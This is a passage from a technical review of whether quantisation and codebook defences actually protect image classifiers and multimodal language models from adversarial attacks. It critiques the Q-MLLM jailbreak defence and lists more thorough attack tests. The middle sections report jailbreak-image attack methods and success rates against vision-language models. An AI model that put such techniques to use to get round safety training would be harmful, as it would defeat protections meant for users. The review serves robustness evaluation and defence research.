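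Some of CRDR's robustness seems real. At a budget of 2/255, the high-realism version kept 36.70% accuracy after 200 steps and 36.92% after 400, so extra steps had stopped helping the attack. JPEG kept 1.44% at that budget. Räber and colleagues argue that masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism, since CRDR's own gradients were among the most effective and the low-realism version had a similarly uneven loss. However, both versions had a much more uneven loss than the classifier alone, so a better attack may still lower the figures. These compressors also have no learned codebook, so the result is stronger evidence for realistic reconstruction than for codebooks.

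### Image tokenisers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested learned codebooks in FuseLIP-B and in models built on UniTok, a tokeniser with eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each. They replaced only the quantiser with the identity and kept the encoder's real gradients. For classification, they used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

The table shows accuracy with the original tokenisers and with versions whose encoders were fine-tuned on images attacked at a budget of 8/255. The last row gives a language model's average accuracy on three sets of questions about images.

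| Model and task | Original: clean | Original: 4/255 | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-B, ten ImageNet classes | 93.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 48.8% |
| FuseLIP-B, Caltech101 objects | 74.4% | 0.0% | 72.4% | 32.8% |
| UniTok, ten ImageNet classes | 99.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 82.7% |
| UniTok, all ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 23.6% |
| UniTok language model, questions | 66.9% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 39.4% |

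With the original encoders, the codebooks gave the classifiers no protection at this budget. A straight-through gradient was enough to break the classifiers, which suggests that the identity attack on speech codecs was weak more because it skipped the encoder and decoder than because it skipped the rounding. The models and data differ too much to confirm this.

In another attack, which needed only the tokeniser, Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed an image until its latent vectors, before rounding, resembled those of a chosen target image. In the examples they show, the UniTok language model then described the target image instead of the original. Branch and colleagues claim, without testing it, that attackers cannot precisely control which codewords are chosen. The attack on UniTok may not have controlled them exactly, but it controlled them enough to change what the model described.

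The fine-tuned encoders are the best evidence here in the defence's favour. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained them without labels and did not change the codebook or any later layers. The encoders were still much more robust, both against attacks on the whole pipeline and on tasks they had not been trained for. In the captioning examples, the language model with a fine-tuned tokeniser still described the original image.

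Training the whole classifier on attacked images made it more robust on its original task, the ten ImageNet classes, where it kept 79.4% accuracy at 2/255, compared with 64.4% for fine-tuning the encoder alone. But its tokeniser did worse on a retrieval task, with 31.8% clean accuracy compared with 58.0% for the tokeniser from encoder-only fine-tuning.

Rounding may contribute to these gains by erasing the small latent shifts that remain after fine-tuning. But the size of the codebook's contribution is unknown without a comparison to the same encoder trained with no quantiser.

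### Q-MLLM and jailbreak images

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for quantisation itself in *Q-MLLM*, a paper on jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a safety-trained model to give answers it would normally refuse. Q-MLLM is a language model that accepts images, based on the design of LLaVA-1.5. It replaces the features of 576 image patches with entries from a codebook of 16,000 vectors, then passes those entries to the language model. A second codebook, with 128 entries, summarises the whole image, and the system refuses images whose entry it associates with harmful content.

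Zhao and colleagues report how often each defence succeeded, so the attack success rates below are 100% minus their figures. ImgJP and VAA use gradients to optimise an image, whereas FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put harmful text or scenes into the picture and need no gradients. CAT is a form of adversarial training for the language model.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | CAT | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, budget 8 | 41.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
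| ImgJP, budget 16 | 45.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 73.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
| VAA, no limit | 50.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| FigStep | 57.0% | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.2% | 41.8% | 3.5% |
| Average | 50.5% | 15.3% | 1.6% |

VAA's 2.5% is one prompt out of 40, and Q-MLLM answered that prompt even without an image, so neither gradient-based attack achieved anything that text alone did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that quantisation stops the attacks by "fundamentally blocking the end-to-end gradient path".

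As evidence, Zhao and colleagues plot the loss the attacker tries to reduce, over 2,000 steps. With LLaVA-1.5 it falls steadily. With Q-MLLM it falls for about 250 steps and then stays flat. Smaller steps hardly change the loss, and larger ones let it fall for about 500 steps before it levels off. The researchers attribute this to the boundaries between codewords, which small steps cannot cross.

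One would also expect these curves from an attack that has got stuck. They don't fit a completely blocked gradient very well, since PGD would then have left the image unchanged and the loss would not have fallen at all. Some gradient apparently reached the pixels, but Zhao and colleagues don't specify which surrogate, if any, produced it. Their training method uses an approximate gradient to get through the codebook, and an attacker with full access, which their threat model assumes, could use the same one.

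They report no attack with soft assignment, no comparison of surrogates, and no attempt to transfer images optimised on LLaVA-1.5. The transfer test would have been especially easy because the two models have similar designs. It would also have tested whether quantisation removes a perturbation known to work, which a stalled attack cannot do.

The results show two of the warning signs, though neither is conclusive here. Attacks without gradients succeeded more often than attacks with them, but the gradient-free attacks are of a different kind, not weaker versions of the gradient-based ones. ImgJP also failed completely even with no limit on the perturbation. For an image classifier, that would prove the attack itself was faulty, since an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a ship, but there may be no image that jailbreaks a given language model.

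Other work suggests that such images can exist. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found that surrogate gradients could produce jailbreak images for a model with quantised image tokens, although the images worked less well with real tokenisation and did not transfer to other models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also show examples of perturbed images making the UniTok language model produce harmful text chosen by the attacker. Both results undermine the general argument that quantisation blocks this kind of optimisation, though neither proves that Q-MLLM is vulnerable.

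Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks based on random search. They expect these to be difficult because an attacker has only 16,000 patch codewords to choose from. But each image uses 576 of them, which allows about 8,000 bits of choice. Q-MLLM may still be more robust than LLaVA-1.5, but its 0% success rates come from attacks that probably failed to search properly.

### Tests for a codebook defence

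Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to state exactly what the attacker knows, to make a specific claim that others can test, and to design new attacks once the defence is final. They also reject artificial limits on computation, such as capping an attack below several thousand steps. For a codebook defence, the experiments above suggest some more specific tests:

- **Compare aware and unaware attacks on the same inputs.** If an aware attack does less damage, it has failed, and its result says little about the defence. Starting it from the unaware perturbation is a simple way to improve it.
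- **Try several surrogates.** These should include the identity for the quantiser alone, the identity for the whole purifier, and soft assignment with a temperature tuned to each model. The attacker should keep real rounding on the forward pass in at least one version.
- **Count an input as robust only if it survives every attack.** If two attacks each fool 40% of inputs, but not the same ones, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own. Together they leave only 20%.
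- **Replace the gradient with random numbers.** If the attack works just as well, its gradients were useless.
- **Add steps until accuracy stops falling.** With high-realism CRDR at 8/255, accuracy was 24.36% after 10 steps, 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400. The budget should also increase until the defence breaks.
- **Attack the latent vectors directly.** Pushing them away from their clean values, or towards those of another image, avoids the quantiser's gradient altogether. Random search and perturbations made for other models provide further checks that don't depend on a surrogate.
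- **Average over the draws of a randomised quantiser.** Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over 10 runs at each step to break a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.
- **Train the same network without the quantiser and attack it just as hard.** Only the difference between the two can be credited to the codebook.
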